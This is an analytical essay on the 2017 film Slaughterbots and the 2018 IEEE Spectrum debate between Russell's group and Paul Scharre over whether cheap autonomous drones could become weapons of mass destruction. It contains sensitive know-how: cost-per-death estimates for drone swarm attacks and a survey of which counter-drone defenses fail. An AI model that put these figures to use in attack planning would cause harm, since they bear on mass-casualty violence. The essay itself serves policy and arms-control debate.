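# The 2018 Defense of the Film "Slaughterbots" by Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark

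## The film, Scharre's critique and the reply

Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'—A Response" in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 23 January 2018. It defends *Slaughterbots*, a short film of November 2017 in which swarms of tiny flying robots hunt down and kill people selected in advance. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, had attacked the film in the same magazine a month earlier. They find it plausible that weapons which choose their own targets could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, meaning that a few people could launch enough of them to kill a very large number. They also think history counts against Scharre's view that a ban would fail or backfire, and they call the hope that an unregulated arms race will make people safer "at best, wishful thinking".

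### The film

*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. It opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presenting a new product to a live audience in the style of a phone launch. The product is a microdrone small enough to sit in a hand, which carries a camera, face recognition software and a small explosive charge. The drone performs some tricks and then destroys the head of a mannequin. Next, the executive plays footage of the drones killing a number of people and says, as Vice quotes the line, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys." The audience claps and laughs. The executive then claims that nuclear weapons are obsolete, that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, and that nothing can stop them.

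After the scene on stage, unknown attackers turn the weapons on members of Congress, then on student activists, and armed police patrol deserted streets. At the end Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds. Common Dreams (2017) printed much of his statement. He calls the film "more than just speculation" because it shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that people already have. He grants that AI could do enormous good, "even in defense", but warns that letting machines choose to kill humans would be devastating to security and freedom. He adds that "the window to act is closing fast."

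Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the film. He told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that he wrote a one-page outline and then met some people who could produce a film. Little of the outline survived, and the executive's presentation, the part most viewers remember, came entirely from the production company. Once they had roughly agreed on a script, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, provided the money. Stewart Sugg directed the film for Space Digital. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's palm.

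### Drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

During production the team kept calling the machines "drones", which Russell knew was the wrong word. To a military audience, a drone is an uncrewed aircraft with a remote pilot who steers it and decides when it attacks. Russell told Crowder that American officials disliked hearing the word used for anything else because they didn't want their existing aircraft brought into treaty talks. So the team came up with ten or fifteen other names, including "slaughterbots".

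Once someone launches an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which FLI hosts, uses the same criterion. It counts armed quadcopters that search for people who fit set criteria as autonomous, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for those. A weapon can be autonomous even if a human is watching it. Heller (2023) quotes the Pentagon's 2023 policy directive, which includes weapons that an operator can override, so long as they can select and attack targets after activation without further input.

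Not every government has used the word this way. In June 2023, Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the British definition required a machine able to grasp "higher-level intent", and that it classed most of what other countries call autonomous weapons as merely "automated". Britain could then promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving anything up, since the definition covered weapons that might never exist. Definitions also differ in academic writing. The 2025 scholarly book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* treats weapons "completely beyond human control" as largely a conceptual possibility. That may well be right, but the weapon in the film is much less independent, because it follows a target list supplied by a person. A good deal of the disagreement over whether *Slaughterbots* is science fiction comes from people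 having different machines in mind.

"Swarm" describes how drones relate to one another. The Nation (2024) describes robot swarms as scores or hundreds of vehicles that communicate, share data about changing conditions and alter their tactics together. A thousand autonomous weapons that don't coordinate are therefore not a swarm, while a group of unarmed camera drones can be one. The film's machines are both autonomous and able to coordinate, which makes the two properties easy to confuse, but the claim by Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark about mass destruction depends only on autonomy.

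### Why Russell wanted a film

The campaign had started with an open letter. Tegmark reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh announced it in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, with more than 1,700 researchers in AI and robotics among the signers. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also signed it. FLI's page now shows 34,378 signatures.

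The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons already outlined much of the film's plot. The signers wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They expected the weapons to become cheap and common because they need no rare raw materials, and eventually to reach the black market, where terrorists and dictators could buy them for assassinations or for killing a chosen ethnic group. The signers asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". However, they compared the weapons to Kalashnikov rifles, which are everywhere, and didn't call them weapons of mass destruction. The film makes mass destruction central to the executive's sales pitch, in which he says the weapons can kill half a city.

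Russell had come to think that the message wasn't getting through to the public, the press or decision-makers. As an example, he told Crowder about a meeting with a very senior US Defense Department official, who said "with a straight face" that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Only Russell's side of this conversation is on record, and he doesn't name the official. If his account is accurate, the official's answer was true but irrelevant, because the campaigners feared what people would do with weapons that obeyed them and had never predicted a revolt of the machines. Russell concluded that if this official didn't understand what the campaigners meant, probably no one else did either, and that a video would show plainly how such weapons become weapons of mass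 destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

*Slaughterbots* (2017) came out in the week that government experts met in Geneva for the first formal talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states decide by consensus. FLI dates its page for the film to 13 November. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, gave an answer close to the official's, saying that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge. *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I*, published by Digital Trends, contrasted his remark with Russell's warning. Russell and FLI screened the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Common Dreams reported that the talks ended with a call for more talks, and that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda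 joined the countries that wanted an outright ban.

The film did far better online than arms control films usually do, with hundreds of thousands of views by early December and more than two million before Christmas. Matt McFarland of CNN called it perhaps the most nightmarish film of 2017. He thought the debate had taken a "sensationalistic" turn as campaigners moved from open letters, petitions and dry phrases such as "armed quadcopters" in 2015 to warnings of "slaughterbots". That's a fair description, and Russell, who had already tried the dry phrases, would hardly dispute it.

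### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Scharre's critique, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, appeared on 22 December 2017. He was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. From 2009 to 2012 he had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Before his policy posts he led a reconnaissance team in the Army Rangers and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a biography on the Future of Life Institute's podcast page. In a 2014 CNAS report, quoted in The Nation, he predicted that swarms would let military forces fight with greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed.

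The four people who replied to Scharre a month later were defending their own work. Russell had conceived the film and spoken its closing appeal. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded FLI and is its president. Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also helped found the institute, and Conn ran its media and outreach. Scharre had helped write American policy. These ties don't make either side's arguments worse, but both sides were involved in the issue before the exchange.

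Scharre closed the exchange on 1 February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He thanked the four for a "thorough, point-by-point reply" and said he wanted to show readers where the two sides disagreed, without arguing the matter again.

### Is the film propaganda?

Scharre wrote in December that the film "works great" as "a piece of propaganda" but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. The word "propaganda" implies at least three complaints: that the film relies on fear, that it hides weak steps in an argument, and that what it shows is false. A film could have any one of these faults without the others.

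The film is clearly meant to frighten. Scharre called it a "dystopian nightmare". When The Conversation set two academics to debate the film, one warned that over-dramatic films might cause panic where the subject needed calm discussion. The other, Wright, a member of a campaign for robot arms control, called the film terrifying and took it as a wake-up call in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*. The January reply accepts in its title that the film provokes fear and maintains that people *should* be afraid. Russell's account of the Skynet meeting explains why the film used fear, since according to him sober explanation had already failed.

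A frightening film can serve a serious purpose. *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, reached some 100 million Americans in one evening, and Kimball (2023), in *40 Years After 'The Day After'*, credits it with moving the country and some of its leaders to reduce the nuclear danger. The comparison with *Slaughterbots* is limited, however, because nuclear missiles already existed in 1983 and nobody doubted what they could do. Nobody had built the stockpile shown in *Slaughterbots*, so whether it is reasonable to fear one depends on how plausible it is that one would be built.

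Scharre's complaint that the film's slick production helps to "gloss over its leaps of logic" has some force. A viewer goes from a product launch to a massacre without having to ask who ordered so many of these weapons, how the attackers got them, or why nobody had a defense. Scharre identified four assumptions the story needs, about mass production, defenses, and terrorists' access and competence, and said they ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces the passage.

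In the film, a salesman says that nothing can stop the weapon. When Crowder asked whether this was salesmanship, Russell first answered, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" and then said that he knew of no effective countermeasures himself. So the claim was also more or less Russell's own view, and the audience couldn't tell whether it was a character's exaggeration or a premise of the argument. I think this complaint succeeds against the film, but it is weaker against Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, because in January they addressed Scharre's objections one at a time, in prose that anyone could check.

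Scharre and the Russian ambassador in Geneva both used the phrase "science fiction", which could mean that the machine can't exist or that the events wouldn't happen. The ambassador plainly meant the machine. Russell recalled in a 2021 BBC interview, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, that the ambassador dismissed the film as "just science fiction" and saw no cause for worry for 25 or 30 years. Russell replied that his colleagues could put such a weapon together in a few months with a few graduate students. He had given Crowder a more careful estimate in December 2017. He said then that it would take a few months to build a single quadcopter that could enter a building, find a particular person and hand over a rose, but that mass-producing a miniature weapon would take a wartime crash project, which he guessed at less than two years. The same month, The Economist looked at US Army research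 and found that nobody yet had the coordination between drones that the film shows, but it expected the idea to look much less fictional by 2022.

Unlike the Russian ambassador, Scharre accepted that the technology was within reach. In February he wrote that people who "agree on what is technologically feasible" still disagree about how it will play out, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark wrote in their conclusion that they "continue to find plausible" the idea of autonomous weapons growing into a scalable means of mass killing, and that many other experts do too. This is enough to rebut the claim that the scenario is impossible, but it leaves open how likely the scenario is, which was Scharre's question.

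FLI gave a bolder answer on 30 November 2021, ahead of another CCW meeting, when it published a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, which passed two million views in just over a week. The new film shows these weapons as the tool of choice for any group that wants to attack particular people or populations, and it backs the Red Cross's call for a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Writing for the institute in *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) said that critics had called the first film unrealistic, but that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". In 2017 the word meant a palm-sized machine that flew in swarms, but Jones applies it to any weapon, regardless of size or number, that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. Under that definition, a single attack by one larger drone would make the statement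 true, but it would be very little evidence that swarms of small drones could kill half a city.

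## The claim that autonomy creates weapons of mass destruction

The distance between one killing and the loss of half a city is a matter of numbers, and Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark think that autonomy removes the limit on numbers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons need no individual human supervision.
2. So a few people can launch almost unlimited numbers of them.
3. So the weapons are potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction (WMDs).
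4. So they reduce human security.

Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark call the move from no supervision to almost unlimited numbers an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". This is true in one sense, because if nobody has to steer each weapon or approve each attack, the number of operators no longer limits how many weapons can be in the air. But somebody still has to pay for the weapons, build them and get them within range, and an army that owns ten can launch only ten. Autonomy logically removes only the limit set by staffing. Concluding that it creates weapons of mass destruction also requires facts about price, delivery and how often a weapon succeeds.

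Russell's own remarks show that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon one of mass destruction. He told Crowder that the mass-destruction property "doesn't apply so much" to submarine warfare or aerial combat. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said he wasn't too worried about swarms of robot tanks, because a new M1A2 tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to kill a city's inhabitants. The $25 million order in the film would buy two tanks. A robot tank needs no more supervision than a microdrone does, so the difference must be the price. It is therefore easier to defend the narrower claim that *cheap* autonomous weapons that target people are potentially WMDs.

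### Software and pilots

Russell told Crowder that once a machine can kill, "you can have as much death as you want." He explained this scalability by comparing killing with web search. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation for each customer, and the company buys more hardware as needed.

The comparison with Google's servers fits the drones' decisions better than their hardware. A program that can find one person can look for a million, and copying it costs almost nothing. But a server can answer one customer after another, whereas the drone in the film destroys itself on its first target, so a million deaths would take at least a million drones. Fireworks are a closer comparison, because one person with a switch can set off any number of rockets, but somebody has to buy each one.

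Russell also thought autonomy offers little to a small attacker. Anyone making a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", he said, since people would do the job better for now. Autonomy becomes necessary with tens of thousands of drones. If he's right, we can learn almost nothing about scalability from an attack by one autonomous drone, because a pilot could have done the same.

The war in Ukraine helps show where that threshold lies. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, by 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian manufacturers were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, which are small attack drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. Ukraine's forces used up more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or roughly 7,000 a day. So human pilots can manage far more than a few dozen, at least when the attacks are spread over time. But to do it,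 Ukraine needed drone companies inside its brigades and a new branch of its armed forces. Russell's point still holds if it is narrowed to say that autonomy matters when a few people want to launch tens of thousands of weapons at once.

### What $25 million buys

The executive claims that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, Nicholas Weaver (2017) estimated that with a $10 million budget he could make such drones for about $200 each if he made enough of them. Weaver is a computer security researcher whose company develops low-cost drones, so this was an informed guess, but he called it a back-of-the-envelope design. At that price, $25 million would buy 125,000 drones.

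| Price per drone | Drones bought | 90% reach a target | 50% reach a target | 25% reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (2017 estimate for a microdrone) | 125,000 | 112,500 | 62,500 | 31,250 |
| $500 (more recent price of a larger drone) | 50,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

Russell told Crowder that 90% reliability would be enough for such a weapon and that "even 50 percent would be fine". The table shows why 50% could be enough. At Weaver's price, that rate means $400 for each target reached, and an attacker could make up for the failures by ordering more drones. If every drone that arrived killed a different person, the 62,500 deaths would be half of a city of 125,000, so the executive's boast is about right for a small city but greatly overstated for a capital.

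Nobody sells the film's weapon, so there is no current price to replace Weaver's. The nearest figures come from Ukraine. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* put an FPV drone at around $400 as the war entered its fourth year, and TechRadar's *Cheaper than an iPhone* reported a price of $500 for a long-range model with AI guidance. Both are much bigger than a microdrone, so the second row of the table is only a rough check. Still, these drones work in a real war and cost just two or three times Weaver's figure.

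This sum leaves out several costs. If Weaver's $10 million comes out of the same money, only enough is left for 75,000 drones. Delivery could cost much more. Alexey Turchin wrote in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) that small drones fly for about ten minutes and cover a kilometer or two, so they need a larger platform to carry them. He expected the platform to cost more than the drones. Such carriers now exist. LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated?* (2026) gave prices of $25,000 to $75,000 for larger Ukrainian attack drones, and noted that one maker's aircraft had carried FPV drones in May 2026. Each carrier would cost as much as 125 to 375 of Weaver's microdrones.

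Aguirre made a similar calculation in 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He assumed $100 per drone and a 50% success rate, then doubled the cost to cover delivery, though the doubling is a guess. That gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths, which he thought comparable to a nuclear strike. A critic replied beneath the post that drones at that price have a range of only about 100 meters, and that those that fly several kilometers cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

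The success rate alone is also not enough to predict the result of an attack. An average of 50% could mean that half the drones arrive every time, or that all of them arrive half the time and none arrive the other half. Identical machines running identical software share the same weaknesses, so one fault or one good countermeasure might stop nearly all of them. Drones that can't coordinate may attack the same person twice, which would lower the number of deaths even if every drone worked.

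### What counts as a WMD

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* quotes the Archbishop of Canterbury in 1937, dreading a war waged with "all the new weapons of mass destruction". In 1946 the United Nations defined them as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". That last clause could cover drones, but it doesn't specify how many deaths would be enough.

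Zachary Kallenborn, a security consultant who specializes in drones and WMDs, has made the fullest case for classifying drone swarms as WMDs. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he noted that the US government alone has used twenty definitions of the term. Some list types of weapon, which doesn't help decide whether to add a new one. Others consider only effects, and would therefore cover the airliners used on September 11. So he asked why governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from other weapons, and found three reasons: how much harm they do, how morally objectionable they are, and the unusual way they injure people.

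Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ a lot from one another. A single nuclear weapon can reliably devastate a city at once. The attacker chooses the place but not who dies there, and fallout may drift elsewhere. According to Kallenborn, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. Chemical weapons depend on wind and temperature and usually affect a smaller area, which can stay dangerous for days or weeks. They killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War. Biological weapons give the attacker the least control, since symptoms may take days to appear and a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people attacked. A drone swarm could cover only the ground its drones can reach, but it would work immediately, leave buildings standing and seek out particular people.

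The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Kallenborn quotes, thought it "inherent in the idea of a WMD" that such a weapon violates the rule against attacking civilians indiscriminately. Kallenborn thinks that autonomous swarms break this rule too, because current software can't reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle, or recognize that a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) warned of almost the opposite danger, that a swarm could select its victims and kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic or religious group.

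Kallenborn and Russell are talking about different abilities, so their claims don't conflict. Sorting people by face or apparent age requires pattern recognition, while judging whether someone is a lawful target requires understanding the situation. A weapon that did the first well and the second badly would be well suited to a massacre. Selectivity is no reason to exclude a weapon from the class of WMDs. As Aguirre points out, a germ that attacked only people with certain genetic markers would almost certainly still count as a WMD, and would probably worry us more than an ordinary one.

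Kallenborn's verdict covers only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. They meet his test on harm, because a swarm can grow past any threshold for mass casualties. They also meet his moral test, but only until recognition software improves. They fail his test on how a weapon injures people, because bombs and bullets are not new. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) suggested, as a rule of thumb, a minimum of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, and admitted that the number was arbitrary. Kallenborn ranked swarms alongside chemical weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons, well below a bomb that destroys a city.

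On its own, the argument about thresholds would also make rifles weapons of mass destruction, because enough soldiers firing them could pass any threshold. Kallenborn's evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is also weak. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he pointed out that Intel went from flying 100 drones together in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, but those drones were unarmed and weren't searching for anyone.

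Aguirre defines a WMD in a way that excludes rifles, as a weapon with which one person can directly cause many deaths without much support, such as an army to command. Ukraine's piloted drones don't qualify, however many people they kill, because they need thousands of pilots. A large stock of the film's microdrones would qualify. But this definition includes scalability, so anyone who accepts it has already granted much of the January article's conclusion. Whether such a stock could exist and reach its victims remains a question of fact.

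The label "weapon of mass destruction" has practical consequences too. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17% of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria, but 63% supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

### Scharre's doubt about scale

Writing from CNAS in February 2018, Scharre predicted that non-state actors (armed groups outside any government) would attack with more drones and more autonomy, and eventually with swarms. But he objected to the label "weapons of mass destruction" because he didn't think these attacks were likely to reach a scale that would make it reasonable.

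Russell gave the best reply four years later. He wrote that if one person at a keyboard could kill a million people with a single command, it was "self-evident" that the weapon was a WMD. He added that a conflict could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas the first use of a nuclear weapon would be unmistakable.

Russell's reply defines the weapon by what it can do, whoever owns it, and this argument succeeds for governments. By Molloy's figures, Ukrainian output rose from about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025, so it's much harder now than in 2018 to doubt that a state could build enough small drones. But Scharre's doubt was about terrorists and rebels. Russell's conditional claim doesn't show that they could get enough drones, and a few dozen homemade ones don't meet any definition of a WMD.

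A global catastrophe would take far more. Turchin rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed one drone per death. At $30 each, the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018, the weapons alone would cost $300 billion. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, so each drone would have to cost $10 or less, and he thought mass production might eventually bring the price near $1. At $400 each, the price of a Ukrainian FPV drone, they would cost $4 trillion. He listed other conditions: a range of over 1,000 kilometers, perhaps using carriers, weapons that outpace defenses, an arms race or world war, and a delay in the arrival of superintelligent AI. He put the risk of extinction from drone swarms at about 1%, a judgment rather than a calculation. He thought it much more likely that drones would add to the destruction in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological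 weapons.

### From mass destruction to less security

Many believe nuclear weapons have made people safer by deterring war. Kallenborn doubts that swarms would do the same. He expects them to be very effective against crowds and infantry, but he thinks an enemy with defenses may not believe the threat. Aguirre adds that leaders would find swarms easier to use than nuclear weapons, since swarms can spare chosen groups and leave a captured city habitable. If both are right, swarms would pose much of the danger of a WMD while doing little to discourage attacks.

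The American and British delegations in Geneva have argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by attacking more accurately. Russell answered that this assumes armies would use them much as they use remotely piloted drones today. If different groups used them more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could be far higher. Aguirre accepts that a responsible military could program its weapons never to attack children or the wounded. But an attacker who wanted to kill those people could leave the restriction out, and more attackers will be able to do so as the weapons become cheaper.

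## Scharre's four objections to the scenario

Scharre thought the film's microdrone massacre could happen only if four assumptions held. As Mind Matters quotes them, the assumptions are that governments mass-produce lethal microdrones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody has an effective defense, governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

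The film's plot works only if all four assumptions Scharre disputes are true. If each had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. They aren't independent, though, because a government that makes millions of microdrones will find it harder to keep track of them than one that makes a few hundred. The warning by Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark also depends on fewer assumptions than the plot does. A government that attacked a city with its own microdrones would need the factories and a target without good defenses, but not terrorists.

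### Mass production

The assumption about production is that governments will mass-produce small lethal drones, and that they will do so to kill civilians in large numbers. According to Turchin's summary, Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies. They also expected most larger drones to become carriers for lethal microdrones. This reply supports the claim about mass production better than the claim about killing civilians, since an army can want many drones just to fight another army.

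Ukraine has made millions of drones a year during the war, which shows that governments will mass-produce small lethal drones. Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, writes that drone strikes cause 80% of the war's casualties. Nearly all of these drones are bigger than the one in the film.

The United States is now reorganizing its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon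 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is good evidence that a major power wants many more drones with more autonomy, but not that anyone in the Pentagon wants to use them on a city.

In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Scharre gave a military reason for doubting that governments would want such a weapon. He thinks autonomous weapons are less useful against people than against equipment. An attack on enemy radars under heavy jamming may be impossible if a human has to approve each strike, but people on foot move slowly enough for a human to stay involved. He granted that the jamming in Ukraine gives armies some reason to want autonomy against individual soldiers too.

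Choussat is far more alarmed than Scharre but agrees with him about motive. He writes that most countries have no reason to build a drone that attacks people indiscriminately, because telling enemies from friends is useful in battle. He thinks the United States and China would gain little from one, since they already have nuclear weapons. He expects the demand to come from smaller states that want to threaten a superpower without nuclear weapons or to arm terrorist proxies cheaply. He doesn't name a state that has started building one.

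But armies can also use battlefield drones on civilians. flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses* relays a report by the journalist Anne Applebaum in The Atlantic about a 52-year-old market vendor in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. A Russian drone chased him around his truck and exploded beside him, and he survived with cuts and a concussion. Russia didn't need a purpose-built weapon for this, so even if Scharre is right that governments won't set out to build microdrones as WMDs, as he may well be, that protects civilians less than his objection suggests. The main limit on killing with today's drones is that most of them still need a pilot.

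### Defenses

In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against microdrones a "farce". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones. He said "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones through, to which Scharre replied that defenders should simply use layers.

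Layered defenses can be very effective. If one barrier stops three in four drones and a second stops three in four of the rest, only one in sixteen gets through, or 3,125 out of 50,000. This assumes that the barriers fail independently and that both are in place wherever the drones arrive.

Russell's doubts mostly concerned that last condition. He told Crowder in December 2017 that the US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be no use against a very large swarm. He thought manufacturers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly swarms might fight off hostile ones, but defenders would have to station them "pretty much everywhere that someone might attack." He also said he knew nothing about classified work. Weaver, the security researcher who estimated the price of a microdrone, called civilian drone defense a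 hard research problem, partly because governments can't spread secret military equipment over cities or put it in the back of police cars.

Scharre mostly asked whether a defender can stop a microdrone, and Russell mostly asked whether anyone can protect a whole population from many of them, so both can be right. The evidence from Ukraine supports Scharre on the first question and gives Russell considerable support on the second.

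Jamming has been the most important defense against drones in Ukraine, according to Choussat. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate. Kallenborn and Plichta (2024), in *Breaking the Shield*, also found that most drone defenses worldwide jam one or the other. Both armies in Ukraine have responded with drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which lets a pilot steer them from up to 40 kilometers away. Radio jamming doesn't stop these drones because they have no radio link. It also wouldn't stop a drone that makes all its decisions on board, so the most common countermeasure of the war would do little against the weapon in the film.

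Nets are the closest thing to Scharre's chicken wire. Ukrainians have hung miles of them over roads and even parts of cities, and without them Russian drones would constantly threaten traffic. The nets show that Scharre was right in principle, but a net protects only what is under it, and a drone that finds a gap can fly freely on the other side.

Cost limits the use of interceptors, whether missiles or other drones. Kallenborn and Plichta point out that many drones are cheaper than the missiles the best air defenses fire at them, and a large attack could use up the missiles. In Ukraine, defenders mostly save interceptors for bigger drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, that fly predictable routes, and use them on small drones as a last resort. Microwave weapons can disable several drones at once if the drones fly close together, but their range is short. They are also poorly suited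 to cities because buildings block much of the energy.

More autonomy can also help defenders. Hackers once used small stickers on a road to trick a Tesla on autopilot into steering toward oncoming traffic, and Kallenborn and Plichta think defenders could fool a drone's recognition software in a similar way. But they warn that this would take precise knowledge of how the drone's software works, which a city's defenders might not have.

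Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drones never reach their targets, which is hard to square with the executive's claim that nothing can stop the weapons. But at $500 a drone, launching four to get one through costs only $2,000. The figure also doesn't apply directly to the film's scenario. Autonomous microdrones would escape some of the jamming that stops piloted ones, which would raise their success rate, but their small size and short range might lower it.

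The people under attack would be different too. Soldiers in Ukraine expect drones and have dug in. Kallenborn and Plichta note that valuable fixed sites may have strong defenses, while mobile or improvised ones have few or none. A market or a school also usually has few or none. A critic of the film in the online discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* thought that simple shelter would keep casualties down. That is plausible for an attack that lasts an hour but less so for a longer one, since people have to come out for food and medical help, and covering every place where they gather would be very expensive.

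### Terrorists' access to the weapons

In his third objection, Scharre doubted that governments would be unable to keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands. He did not extend this to improvised weapons, writing that "there is nothing we can do" to stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, any more than governments can stop them from driving cars into crowds.

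According to Turchin's summary, Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied that terrorists can get many drones. Russell had already conceded part of Scharre's point when he told Crowder that such groups would gradually find it easier to build autonomous weapons, or at least a few of them. Both sides therefore expected terrorists to have some autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether terrorists could have thousands of good ones. That depends partly on whether a treaty would keep mass-produced weapons off the market.

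Since 2018, the clearest case of a non-state actor with a steady supply of weapons has been the Houthis, the Iran-backed armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Kallenborn and Plichta describe several attacks in which the Houthis used simple uncrewed boats full of explosives against the Saudi-led coalition. Scharre's assumption doesn't quite cover this case, because he asked whether governments are able to keep weapons from terrorists, and a state sponsor may be able to do so but choose to supply them anyway.

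Choussat thinks controlling drones will be very difficult even without state sponsors. Drones are simple, their parts are ordinary consumer goods, and sanctions haven't stopped Russia from getting enough parts for mass production. Russia and China have also shown they are willing to help allies with military designs. He concludes that even terrorists could perhaps get large numbers of drones by making them, smuggling them or relying on a state sponsor. The Russian example is weaker evidence about terrorists than it seems, because Russia has factories, a wartime budget and long borders, and a group in hiding has none of these.

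By October 2025, Scharre had moved closer to his critics' view on this. He told 80,000 Hours that cheap drones benefit less capable actors the most, because a group no longer has to buy a fighter jet to get some air power. He cited Ukraine's Black Sea campaign, in which drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. He expected others to copy it.

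### Large coordinated attacks

Two weeks after Scharre's critique appeared, unidentified attackers sent a group of homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre counted 13 drones in his February 2018 reply, which DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, reprinted in part. Turchin cites a news report and gives 31, which looks like the same digits swapped. Thirteen is almost certainly right, since Russia's defense ministry gave the same number at the time, with ten drones heading for the air base and three for a naval facility. The ministry said its forces shot down seven, took control of the other six electronically, and suffered no damage. Turchin puts the damage in the millions of dollars and the cost of each drone at about $200.

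Scharre called this a "saturation attack", an attempt to overwhelm a defense with numbers. He mentioned another from the same weeks, in which three remote-controlled boats attacked a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Non-state actors could clearly coordinate some kind of attack, but Scharre's objection was that they could not necessarily coordinate a large one. If Russia's account is accurate, the attack on the base also supports his view of defenses, at least for military bases with air defenses.

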